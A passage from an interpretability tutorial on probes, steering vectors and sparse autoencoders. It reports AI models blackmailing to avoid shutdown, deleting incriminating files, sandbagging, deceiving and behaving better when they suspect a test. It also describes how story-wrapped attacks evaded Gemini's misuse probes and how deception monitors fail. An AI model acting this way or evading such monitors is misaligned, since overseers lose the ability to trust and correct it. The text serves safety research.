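Here w is a direction in activation space, b is a constant, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Fitting means choosing the w and b that make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty that keeps w small.

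A quicker method sets w to the average activation for label 1 minus the average for label 0. Suppose there are two dimensions and the averages are (2, 1) and (0, 1). Then w is (2, 0), and setting b = −2 makes p 50% at the midpoint between the averages. For a new activation (1.5, 3), w · h + b is 1 and p is 73%. This difference of means is less prone to overfitting, but unlike logistic regression, it can't take correlations between coordinates into account.

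The fourth step is essential because, in 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 400 activations perfectly, even if the researcher assigned the labels by tossing a coin. The held-back texts also have to be absent from the training data. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) examined a published test for predicting whether a model will refuse a request, and found that 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data.

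Researchers usually report the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random text with the property higher than a random text without it. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold the researcher sets for a "yes".

A few positive examples can be enough to start. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes for spam and for dishonest answers on one to ten positive examples. Using hundreds or thousands of negative examples, rather than as many negatives as positives, raised the AUC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average. This advantage almost disappeared with 50 or more positives. For spam, doubling the number of positives with examples generated by a language model helped about as much as doubling it with real ones, but multiplying the number by ten or more with generated examples made the probes worse.

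### Layer, position and pooling

The researcher can fit a probe at every layer and compare the probes on a validation set that is separate from the final test set. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) uses the earliest layer that reaches the highest validation AUC, which was a middle layer for most of its probes.

A probe's training examples can matter far more than the layer it reads. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. Prompt wording in the training examples accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' scores, while the layer accounted for 2.7% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. The study tried only three layers, none of them early.

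A text of n tokens has n activations at each layer, and the researcher has to reduce them to one score. The last token is a common choice because attention can bring information there from the whole text. The researcher can also average over all tokens or take the highest score. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily in the average.

The choice can matter a lot when texts vary in length. Suppose an attack takes up 50 tokens that each score 4, and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 1.5, so the probe flags the attack. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, and the probe misses it.

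Google DeepMind had this problem with probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained most of their probes on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tested them on prompts that ran to around a million tokens and were mostly computer code.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
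| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, highest-scoring 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Taking the highest moving average finds the buried attacks, but a long prompt also gives harmless passages many more chances to score highly. Attention within short windows worked about as well as training on long prompts, which took 22 times the resources. Neither method solved the problem of deliberately disguised attacks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as part of a story, the window probe missed 42% of them. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini.

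### What a high score shows

If a linear probe does well on new texts, the property is linearly decodable from that layer and position, at least for texts like those in the dataset. The model may still not use the information. In the vision transformers, for example, probes recovered a count from tokens that no longer affected the answer. A low score doesn't show that the model lacks the information, because it may represent the property at another position or in a form that a linear probe can't decode.

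The probe may also have learned something that merely accompanies the named property. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) illustrates this with two probes for whether a restaurant review praises the service. Let T be 1 if the review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and let N be the same for the food. One probe's score is T, and the other's is T + 0.5N. The second probe gives 1 or 1.5 to every review that praises the service and 0 or 0.5 to every other review, so both probes have a perfect AUC. However, rewriting the comments about the food changes only the second probe's score.

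Klein trained probes to detect opinions about service, using reviews in which the opinions of service and food agreed 90% of the time. On Qwen2.5-7B, nine probes were statistically tied with the best one on accuracy. When Klein tested them on pairs of reviews that differed only in the opinion of the food, the service score moved by 54–83% of the gap between good and bad service, depending on the probe. For probes trained to distinguish surgeons' biographies from nurses', changing only the person's gender moved the score by 9–42% of the corresponding gap.

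Training on data where the two properties agreed only half the time removed most of this effect. If the researcher can't rebalance the data, it helps to choose the probe that does best on examples where the properties disagree. For Qwen on the biographies, this rule reduced the average effect of gender from 22% to 13% of the gap and lowered AUC by only 0.001. But the researcher has to think of the second property beforehand and label it too.

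### Control tasks

A powerful enough probe can learn a task that has little to do with how the model organises its information. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with meaningless labels. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. A probe can predict these tags reliably in new sentences only if it recognises the word and has memorised its tag.

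Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes are similarly accurate on the real task, but the MLP can memorise almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Which layer looks best also depends on whether accuracy or selectivity is compared. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second.

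Selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe, because the activations contain the word's identity, which is the information the control task requires. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raised a similar objection after its method, which prompts a model instead of training a separate classifier, reached 74.5% on a control task. The method would have ranked worst of those tested by selectivity, but the paper's other experiments suggested it was the best.

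For a probe on whole texts, shuffling the labels at random is a weaker test, since any probe should then score about 50% on new texts. Random labels are more informative when they follow a shortcut the probe could use, such as the template a text came from. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a state from a chain of thought would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. When the researchers shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, all 50 of their main probes beat the controls, by 0.26–0.28 in AUC on average, so the probes had found something besides position.

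### Probes on sparse autoencoder latents

Some researchers hoped that probes would generalise better if they used a sparse autoencoder's latents instead of raw activations, since each latent is supposed to match one concept. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two labels and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression on the raw activations.

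"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? A Case Study in Sparse Probing" tested whether adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes to a researcher's usual methods improves results. For each dataset, the method with the best validation score was selected, first from the usual methods alone and then with SAE probes included. With plenty of clean data, SAE probes were selected on 14 datasets, but the average test score fell slightly. Adding them also didn't help when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, SAE probes did worse on average when some labels were wrong or when the test texts differed from the training texts.

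One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French. Its label mentioned living rooms, but a researcher could not have told from the label that the latent depended on the language.

Earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes, and the choice of baseline may explain part of the difference. In tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on only 2.2% of datasets when both used the last token. The share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use every token and the ordinary probes still used only the last one. It fell to 8.7% when both could use every token.

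The SAE latents did help the researchers notice a flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written text. One latent that separated the two with an AUC of 0.82 responded mainly to punctuation, and the AI texts ended in a full stop more often than the human texts. But the researchers could have found this without an SAE, because an ordinary probe also scored punctuation highest when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text.

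### Deception probes

Much recent work builds on a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the original team wrote the same factual statement as the model's reply to two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a deceptive person. They fitted a logistic regression to the activations on the statement, leaving out the last five tokens so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the finished statement was true. The probe reached AUCs above 0.96 on tests in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed. It also flagged honest answers as deceptive, and later work found similar false alarms on fiction and role-play.

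The result does not carry over well to other tests. Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B and got an average AUC of 0.689 over ten datasets. The AUC was 0.374, worse than chance, on one set of questions where a model was pressured to lie. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. So the activations contained the information needed to separate the labels, but the direction learned from instructed pretence often failed to capture it. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* reports a similar gap on five smaller models, with AUCs of about 0.9 on the training dataset and an average of 0.468 on others.

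Von Klinski and colleagues investigated what such probes learn instead. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer factual questions both as itself and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Every false answer followed a character prompt, so a probe could score well by detecting the prompt. To rule this out, they also tested true and false answers after the same character prompt. In another test, the model had to put its answer to a sum in square brackets, but only the false answer followed this rule. For 7 + 6, for example, the true answer was written "(13)" and the false one "[11]".

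| What the probe was trained on | AUC, each answer after its own prompt | AUC, both after the character prompt | AUC, true answer breaks the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| As above, plus questions with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

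An AUC close to zero means the probe consistently ranks answers in the wrong order. The first three probes apparently rely on obedience to an instruction as a sign of truth, since the two usually go together in their training data. The last row is the researchers' own probe, whose training data separates the two, so its perfect score on the bracket test isn't surprising. Its score on the characters is better evidence. But passing the known tests doesn't rule out a shortcut that nobody has tested for. For example, on Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the bracket test and two similar ones, but scored 0.171 on the characters when both answers followed the same prompt.

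### Why deception is hard to label

All these scores depend on the labels being right. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve some goal.

It is difficult to tell whether a model is acting strategically or by reflex. If developers fine-tune a model to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice, it may have learned only a response to the name, without representing what Alice will believe. To find out, researchers would have to vary the situation in many ways and check whether the behaviour depends on what the other party knows.

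Role-play is another problem. In one test from a popular honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. This counts as dishonest under the benchmark's rules, but the model may have taken the prompt as a request for fiction, in which case it wasn't trying to deceive the user.

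A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. When they told it to pretend to be Qwen, it dropped the claim easily. They think the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake.

Labelling only statements that the model knows to be false removes the need to establish intent, but we still have to establish what the model believes. Labels based on an admission in the chain of thought are fairly reliable for current models, but any deception the model doesn't admit there is labelled honest. Training a model to lie doesn't guarantee that it knows its statements are false. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving found that many models built for such tests may not believe the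 opposite of what they say. They trained 13 of their own, with evidence from the chain of thought that each held the hidden belief. Detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt had told the model to lie, but every detector based on activations, including probes, did much worse when the model had been trained to lie.

Wrong labels can make a probe look better or worse than it is. A probe that doesn't flag the secret service agent's story scores lower on the benchmark, even if its developers don't want it to flag fiction.

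### When the behaviour is rare

Even with perfect labels, a probe that does well in testing can raise mostly false alarms if the behaviour it detects is rare. Suppose the behaviour occurs in 1 of every 1,000 cases, and the probe detects 90% of those but also flags 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 cases, it would correctly flag 90 of the 100 real ones and wrongly flag 999 of the other 99,900. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, would be right.

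In general, if r is the detection rate (also called recall), f the false-positive rate and q the share of cases with the behaviour, then

share of alarms that are right = rq / (rq + f(1 − q))

On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds, q is 0.5 and 99% of the same probe's alarms are correct. For half of its alarms to be correct when q is 1 in 1,000, the probe would need a false-positive rate of 0.09%. By the 3/n rule for events that never occur, verifying that rate requires at least 3,300 ordinary texts with no false alarms. A probe can have a high AUC and still have this problem, because the AUC averages over all thresholds and only the strictest ones matter here.

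Kramár and colleagues took this into account when they set their thresholds, weighting the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the 8% of prompts where the probe was least sure. The combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Gemini alone, though the uncertainty in this result was large.

A probe can still save a lot of work during exploration when only 8% of the cases it flags are real examples. Reading the flagged cases turns up about one real example in 12, compared with one in 1,000 when reading cases at random.

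### A probe in an hour

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model's activations represent whether a question rests on a false premise, even though the model answers as if the premise were true. The researcher can have a language model write 200 pairs of questions that differ only in whether the premise is true, and check a sample by hand. Saving the activations at the end of each question and fitting a probe at every layer takes a few minutes on a small model. If no probe beats chance, there is little reason to pursue the idea at that position. If the probes do well, the researcher can test them on questions of a different style and topic, and on cases where the obvious shortcuts would give the wrong answer. A classifier trained only on the text of the questions provides a baseline, as in the earlier check for confounds.

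Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses for causal tests. Researchers can use the probe's direction w directly in such a test, by steering the model along it or ablating it.

Sometimes an even cruder probe is enough. Barez and colleagues describe one that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. The probe was the difference between average activations for contrasting answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. This direction detected the trigger with an AUC above 0.99, even though it was built without examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. Activations with and without the trigger were so far apart that many directions would have separated them. A similar probe, built from a single question about being a helpful AI, scored only 0.549 on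 von Klinski and colleagues' character test.

Reading the texts on which a probe confidently disagrees with the labels can also reveal labeling errors. Kantamneni and colleagues did this for a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Most of the sentences that their probe marked as ungrammatical but the dataset labeled grammatical were in fact ungrammatical. They then had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote disagreed with the dataset's label on a quarter of them.

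## Steering: adding a direction and watching the behaviour

A probe can find a direction that the model never uses. Steering along that direction tests whether it can affect what the model does.

### Making the vector

The usual steering vector is the same difference of means that serves as a quick probe:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Here h⁺ stands for activations at one layer on prompts with some property, and h⁻ for those on prompts without it. To steer, the researcher gives the model a new prompt and changes the activation at that layer, often at every token position:

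h → h + αv

The number α sets the steering strength, and a negative α pushes the activation away from the property. Setting α to 1 moves the average activation for inputs without the property to the average for inputs with it.

Each activation also reflects its prompt's topic and wording, and averaging reduces this noise. If an unrelated coordinate varies between prompts with standard deviation σ, its standard error in v is σ√(2/n) for n prompts per set, or 0.45σ for 10 prompts and 0.14σ for 100. Consistent with this, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that 10 examples were enough to capture a vector's direction, but 100 or more allowed stronger steering before the text became incoherent. Averaging doesn't remove a confound present in every pair.

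Persona vectors are also differences of means. For a trait such as sycophancy (insincere flattery), the pipeline in Anthropic's *Persona vectors* generates prompts that elicit opposing behaviours, then subtracts the average activations for responses without the trait from the average for responses with it. The activations for the trait come from the model displaying it, and may differ from those produced when the model reads about it. The researchers then add the vector to the model's activations to check that it produces the trait.

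### Sweeping the strength

Nanda recommends an exercise to newcomers that covers the whole procedure:

1. Have a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones.
2. Run a small model such as GPT-2 small on them and save the residual stream at the middle layer. Leave out each prompt's first token, whose activation is often abnormally large.
3. Subtract the sad average from the happy one.
4. Add the vector at a range of strengths while the model responds to some other prompts.
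5. Have a language model rate how happy the responses seem.

The fourth step needs a range of α values because steered behaviour varies a lot with α. In the invented example results below, strength is the length of the added vector as a fraction of the residual stream's average length, and ratings are out of 10.

| Strength | Happiness | Happiness with a random vector | Fluency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
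| −0.3 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 8.8 |
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.1 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 9.1 |
| 0.3 | 7.6 | 5.1 | 8.7 |
| 0.6 | 8.9 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| 1.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.1 |

The rows from −0.3 to 0.3 are useful because the text stays fluent. In those rows, happiness rises steadily with α, falls when α is negative, and hardly changes with the random vector. Happiness is highest at 0.6, but the outputs may be something like "joy joy wonderful joy", which a grader could easily rate as happy. At 1.2 the text has broken down, so the low happiness score isn't evidence about the concept. A researcher who had tried only 0.1 and 1.2 would have concluded that the vector didn't work.

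Geometry explains much of the breakdown. Suppose the activation h has length 100 and the added vector is perpendicular to it. If the added vector has length 20, the cosine between the old and new activations is 0.98, so the original information is nearly intact. The cosine falls to 0.71 at length 100 and 0.20 at length 500. At length 500, the activations at all positions point in almost the same direction regardless of the text, and normalisation shrinks what is left of the original.

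Steering can also do damage before the text turns to gibberish. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* steers Qwen3.6-27B between expecting a script to check its answer and expecting a person to rate it. Steering in either direction slightly reduced accuracy on competition maths. When steered strongly towards expecting a human grader, the model more often wrote warm, conversational prose about the problem without committing to an answer. A fluency score alone would probably not detect this, so it helps to run a few tasks with known answers at each steering strength.

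### Random vectors and side effects

Adding any large enough vector will change a model's behaviour, so researchers repeat the experiment with random vectors of the same length as a control. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any given direction is typically about 1/64, so the random vector contains very little of the concept. But a model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random vector may disturb the model less than one made from real activations. Random SAE latents, or contrasts between sentences about an unrelated topic, are therefore stricter controls.

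Even a random vector can have surprising effects. A reader of the work on automated grading pointed out that its prompts differed in both who graded and what the grader rewarded, since the script checked for a correct answer and the person judged overall quality. The reader built a separate vector for each difference, removed their overlap, and compared them with a random vector of the same length. The table shows how often the model took a lethal action or leaked information in simulated scenarios, at steering strengths of −0.3 and +0.3.

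| Vector | Lethal action, − / + | Leaking, − / + |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 14% / 84% | 34% / 92% |
| Who grades | 32% / 74% | 82% / 90% |
| What the grader rewards | 22% / 92% | 38% / 92% |
| Random | 54% / 36% | 94% / 48% |

Reversing the random vector changed the leaking rate by 46 points, compared with 8 points for the vector about who grades. One random vector isn't enough to tell whether a 46-point change is unusual. Testing ten or twenty would show how large an effect random vectors tend to have.

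Researchers also need to measure side effects. In early work on GPT-2 XL, described in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Conmy and Nanda added a vector at different strengths and plotted both the share of outputs containing words from a target list and the model's prediction error on ordinary text. A good vector raises the share of outputs with target words without raising the error much. By this standard, a single SAE latent for anger did better than the vector it came from, which was the difference between activations on "Anger" and "Calm". Billa instead divides the rise in the target word's probability by the change in the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts.

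### Has the vector only made a word more likely?

Counting words is a crude measure. Conmy and Nanda's list missed an angry output that called someone a fool, and it would count an output in which a man denies being a wedding planner and then says he is one. More importantly, a vector could raise the count without affecting anything we would call anger. As with the steering experiments that used the logit lens, the vector may just promote the tokens it projects onto.

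To make a claim about a broader concept, the researcher has to rule out this direct route. If "happy" and "joy" top the lens's list for v, the grader should rate something that doesn't depend on those words, such as whether the model predicts that a story will end well. The researcher can also steer only while the model processes the prompt, so that the vector can influence later tokens only through attention to the prompt. Nanda's group did something similar when it subtracted its meta-token vectors while Qwen processed a pun.

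### What a successful result establishes

If the vector beats its controls, the researcher can say that pushing activations along v causes the behaviour in this model, at this layer, on prompts like these. This doesn't show that the model normally produces the behaviour this way, because steering may put it in a state it never reaches by itself. Conmy and Nanda, for example, got their angriest outputs by adding the anger latent at over 30 times the size it had on the word "Anger". Researchers can guard against this by measuring how far ordinary activations extend along v and distrusting effects that appear only beyond that range.

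Evidence that a model normally uses a direction has to come from cases where the behaviour already occurs. The researcher can check whether the direction is active in those cases, whether its strength predicts when the behaviour happens, and whether removing it reduces the behaviour. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* treats these as separate questions for deliberate underperformance in Llama-3.1-8B. Its direction for "I'm being evaluated" distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUC of about 0.81 but, as the title indicates, did not detect the sabotage.

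### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with other ways of controlling Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They sampled 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model, using the labels of published SAE latents as the source. Methods that learn from examples got 144 examples per concept, half of which were responses that included the concept.

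The steered model then answered ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (c), how well it followed the instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.2. If any of the three is zero, the overall score is zero, so an answer that only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" scores zero. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and reported scores on the other half, so that a lucky choice of strength would not inflate a method's score.

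Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. Among the steering methods, only the researchers' own ReFT-r1 came close. It trains a single direction both to detect the concept and to steer. Difference-of-means vectors steered worse than ReFT-r1 but better than SAE latents. They were also among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept, so a direction can be a good detector and still steer poorly.

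A prompt is clearly the first thing to try for controlling a model. The result matters less to a researcher who wants to know whether a direction has an effect, because a prompt can't answer that question. But it does mean that a failed steering attempt is weak evidence against a hypothesis, since steering often fails on concepts the model clearly has.

The SAE result has since become less clear. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to choose and relabel SAE latents, and got close to the benchmark's scores for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Part of the original problem therefore seems to have been poorly chosen and labelled latents. However, a researcher who has labelled examples can compute a difference of means in seconds. Nanda reports in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the Google DeepMind team found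 SAEs "actually pretty great" for suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but worse than steering vectors and probes when researchers already knew the concept.

### Concepts that resist steering

Average scores hide a lot of variation between prompts. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts a 2024 finding by Tan and colleagues that the same vector can work on some inputs and have little effect, or the opposite effect, on others. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues tried seven ways of writing the contrasting prompts, and none was clearly best. All seven steered in the right direction on average, but their effects varied greatly between samples and were often the opposite of what was intended.

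Braun and colleagues found that steering works better when the differences between paired activations point in similar directions, and when the activations with and without the behaviour are well separated. To see why the first condition matters, suppose half the pairs differ by (3, 1) and the other half by (−1, 1). Their average is (1, 1), which is at right angles to (−1, 1), so steering along it does nothing useful for the second half. Computing the cosines between the differences takes seconds once the activations are available, and if they are low, the "concept" may be several different things.

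A follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), found that the vectors from the seven kinds of prompt differed but tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. It concludes that unreliability comes mainly from how the model represents the behaviour and that better training data can't fix it. Seven kinds of prompt are rather few to rule out better data as a fix, but rewording the prompts again is probably not the best use of time.

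*What Can We Actually Steer?* found hallucination, deception and power seeking among the easiest behaviours to amplify, with hallucination scores rising by 60 points. Steering often failed to make the model follow rules such as starting every sentence with a vowel. The paper suggests that misaligned behaviours are "primitive" drives in the model. But many kinds of disturbance may make a model less accurate, which would also explain the rise in hallucination. The paper also found no link between how far apart the two averages were and how well steering worked. This needn't contradict Braun and colleagues, since two groups can have distant averages and still overlap if each is widely spread.

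Vectors also tend to lose strength outside the setting they came from. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) took 36 vectors from prompts that elicit a style and applied them while the model summarised texts or wrote emails, where the traits appeared much less strongly. Combining up to four vectors weakened each trait and made the text less coherent, and no way of combining them avoided the trade-off. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a more hopeful result. Researchers made ten persona vectors, one for each end of each Big Five personality dimension, and found that they could add and subtract them.

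### Which latents will steer?

Researchers who steer with latents from a learned dictionary also face the problem that several latents can look alike but have different effects. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (*Circuits Updates*, May 2026) asked one of Anthropic's models for the colour of grass. Two latents were active on the prompt, and both had top examples about green and promoted the word "green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

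They told the two apart by looking at which later latents each one feeds into. They calculated the strength of each connection from the model's weights, then adjusted it for how often the connected latents are active together on real text. The latent that mattered was connected to latents for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other was connected to latents for web page colour codes. When they asked the model for the code for green, suppressing this second latent did change the answer, to the code for blue.

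A broader test of the idea used ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent steered the model on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each group from most to least likely to steer the model. The score is (rank of the right latent − 1) / (number of candidates − 1), so 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5.

| Information given about each latent | Average score |
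| --- | --- |
| Texts that most activate it | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream latents | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The first two rows are barely better than guessing, so labels are an unreliable way to choose which latents to steer. Downstream connections help modestly, but ten groups is a small sample, and Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat the work as preliminary. They also tried using downstream connections to choose among latents related to desperation, in a test where Claude Haiku 4.5 can blackmail someone to avoid shutdown. Only one candidate had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it, and it was the only one that led to blackmail when used for steering.

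### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the awareness of being tested

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic steered it to find out how much of its good behaviour in tests depended on recognising that they were tests, whether or not it said so. The model never misbehaved on 100 artificial scenarios that tempted it to do something like delete evidence against itself, but in over 80% of cases it said that the scenario looked like a test.

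Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes fourteen vectors that might represent the model's recognition that it is being tested. Ten were SAE latents, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". Each of the other four was the difference between the activations on the last tokens of two short texts. One pair contrasted an AI undergoing testing through a simulated conversation with an AI having a conversation with a user. The researchers steered away from each vector at every token position. They chose the steering strengths by trial and error and used a classifier to exclude garbled transcripts.

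| Test | Voiced suspicion, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered | Misaligned, older Claude Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 artificial scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| 50 research sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

On the artificial scenarios, every vector reduced how often the model voiced suspicion, but most left the rate of misaligned actions at zero or between 1% and 5%. As a control, the researchers steered with ten random SAE latents, scaled to the same length as the chosen latents. These reduced voiced suspicion less and produced no misaligned actions. The control doesn't fully cover the four vectors from pairs of texts, because the researchers hadn't scaled those vectors to that length.

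Anthropic also looked for evidence that the model uses these directions when it isn't steered. It took ten responses to each scenario from an earlier version of the model, which misbehaved often enough to study. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of four of the latents was slightly better than chance at predicting which were misaligned. The same latents had become more active on such scenarios during training. Anthropic concludes that recognising tests explains part of the model's good behaviour. It thinks much of the improvement was genuine, however, since the steered model still behaved at least as well as Claude Sonnet 4.

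Nanda uses the case to argue for simple methods. Interpretability researchers had spent years trying to reverse-engineer models almost completely, but in his account none of that helped here, and the method that worked was to "subtract the difference in activations on a single pair of prompts". This understates the role of the SAEs, which supplied ten of the fourteen vectors and first drew attention to the latents for fake content. But his point about effort is fair, because anyone with access to a model's activations can make a vector from two sentences in a few minutes.

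### Did steering change something else?

Steering may have changed behaviour without making the model believe the situation was real. In one transcript, the steered model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about whether it should, which Anthropic says is unusual. Steering may simply have impaired its reasoning. That explanation fits a second transcript less well, because the model wrote that using some private data would violate the rules, then used it anyway.

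The vectors may also combine awareness of tests with something about ethics. Anthropic considers this less likely because the contrasting texts don't mention good or bad behaviour. But neither did the texts about automated and human grading, and steering between them still changed how often Qwen took lethal actions. A commenter on *Tim Hua's Shortform* adds that steering could make the model less willing to say controversial things. The model would then voice less suspicion even if it was as suspicious as before.

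Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* summarises the most troubling evidence, a replication by the UK AI Security Institute on the open model GLM-5. One control vector, made from two sentences about placing a book on the bottom or top shelf, changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector designed to suppress awareness of tests. Steering towards the bottom shelf usually led to blackmail, and steering towards the top shelf led the model to say that it was in a test. The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably detected a real effect. The team steered at all layers at once, as in a later Anthropic experiment, so the problem may be smaller in the Sonnet 4.5 work.

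Results on newer Claude models are mixed. Hua reports that steering Opus 4.5 made it voice less suspicion that it was being tested, but had little effect on misaligned behaviour. Hua guesses that training had made the model less reliant on that suspicion as a reminder to behave well. In a later system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Anthropic reports that one vector increased misaligned behaviour, while the other vectors and random controls had much smaller effects. Anthropic also used an activation oracle to estimate suspicion that the model didn't voice, and steering reduced that as well.

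Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, avoided some of this ambiguity by training a model to behave differently when it was being tested. They made the steering vector from the model as it was before that training, so the vector couldn't have picked up the planted behaviour directly. Steering with it made the trained model act as it would in deployment, even on prompts that looked like tests.

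## Sparse autoencoders: splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of features from unlabelled activations, so a researcher doesn't have to name a concept first, as they usually would to build a probe or a steering vector. A stuck researcher can look at which latents are active on a puzzling token to get a list of things the model might be representing there.

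### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The encoder turns an activation h into a list of latent values f, and the decoder turns f into an approximation of the activation, h′:

f = ReLU(W_e(h − b_d) + b_e)

h′ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of W_e, with its entry in the constant vector b_e, determines when one latent is active and how strongly. The matching column of W_d is the direction that this latent adds to the reconstruction, and training usually keeps its length at one. The vector b_d is a constant starting point for every reconstruction. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average of

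‖h − h′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

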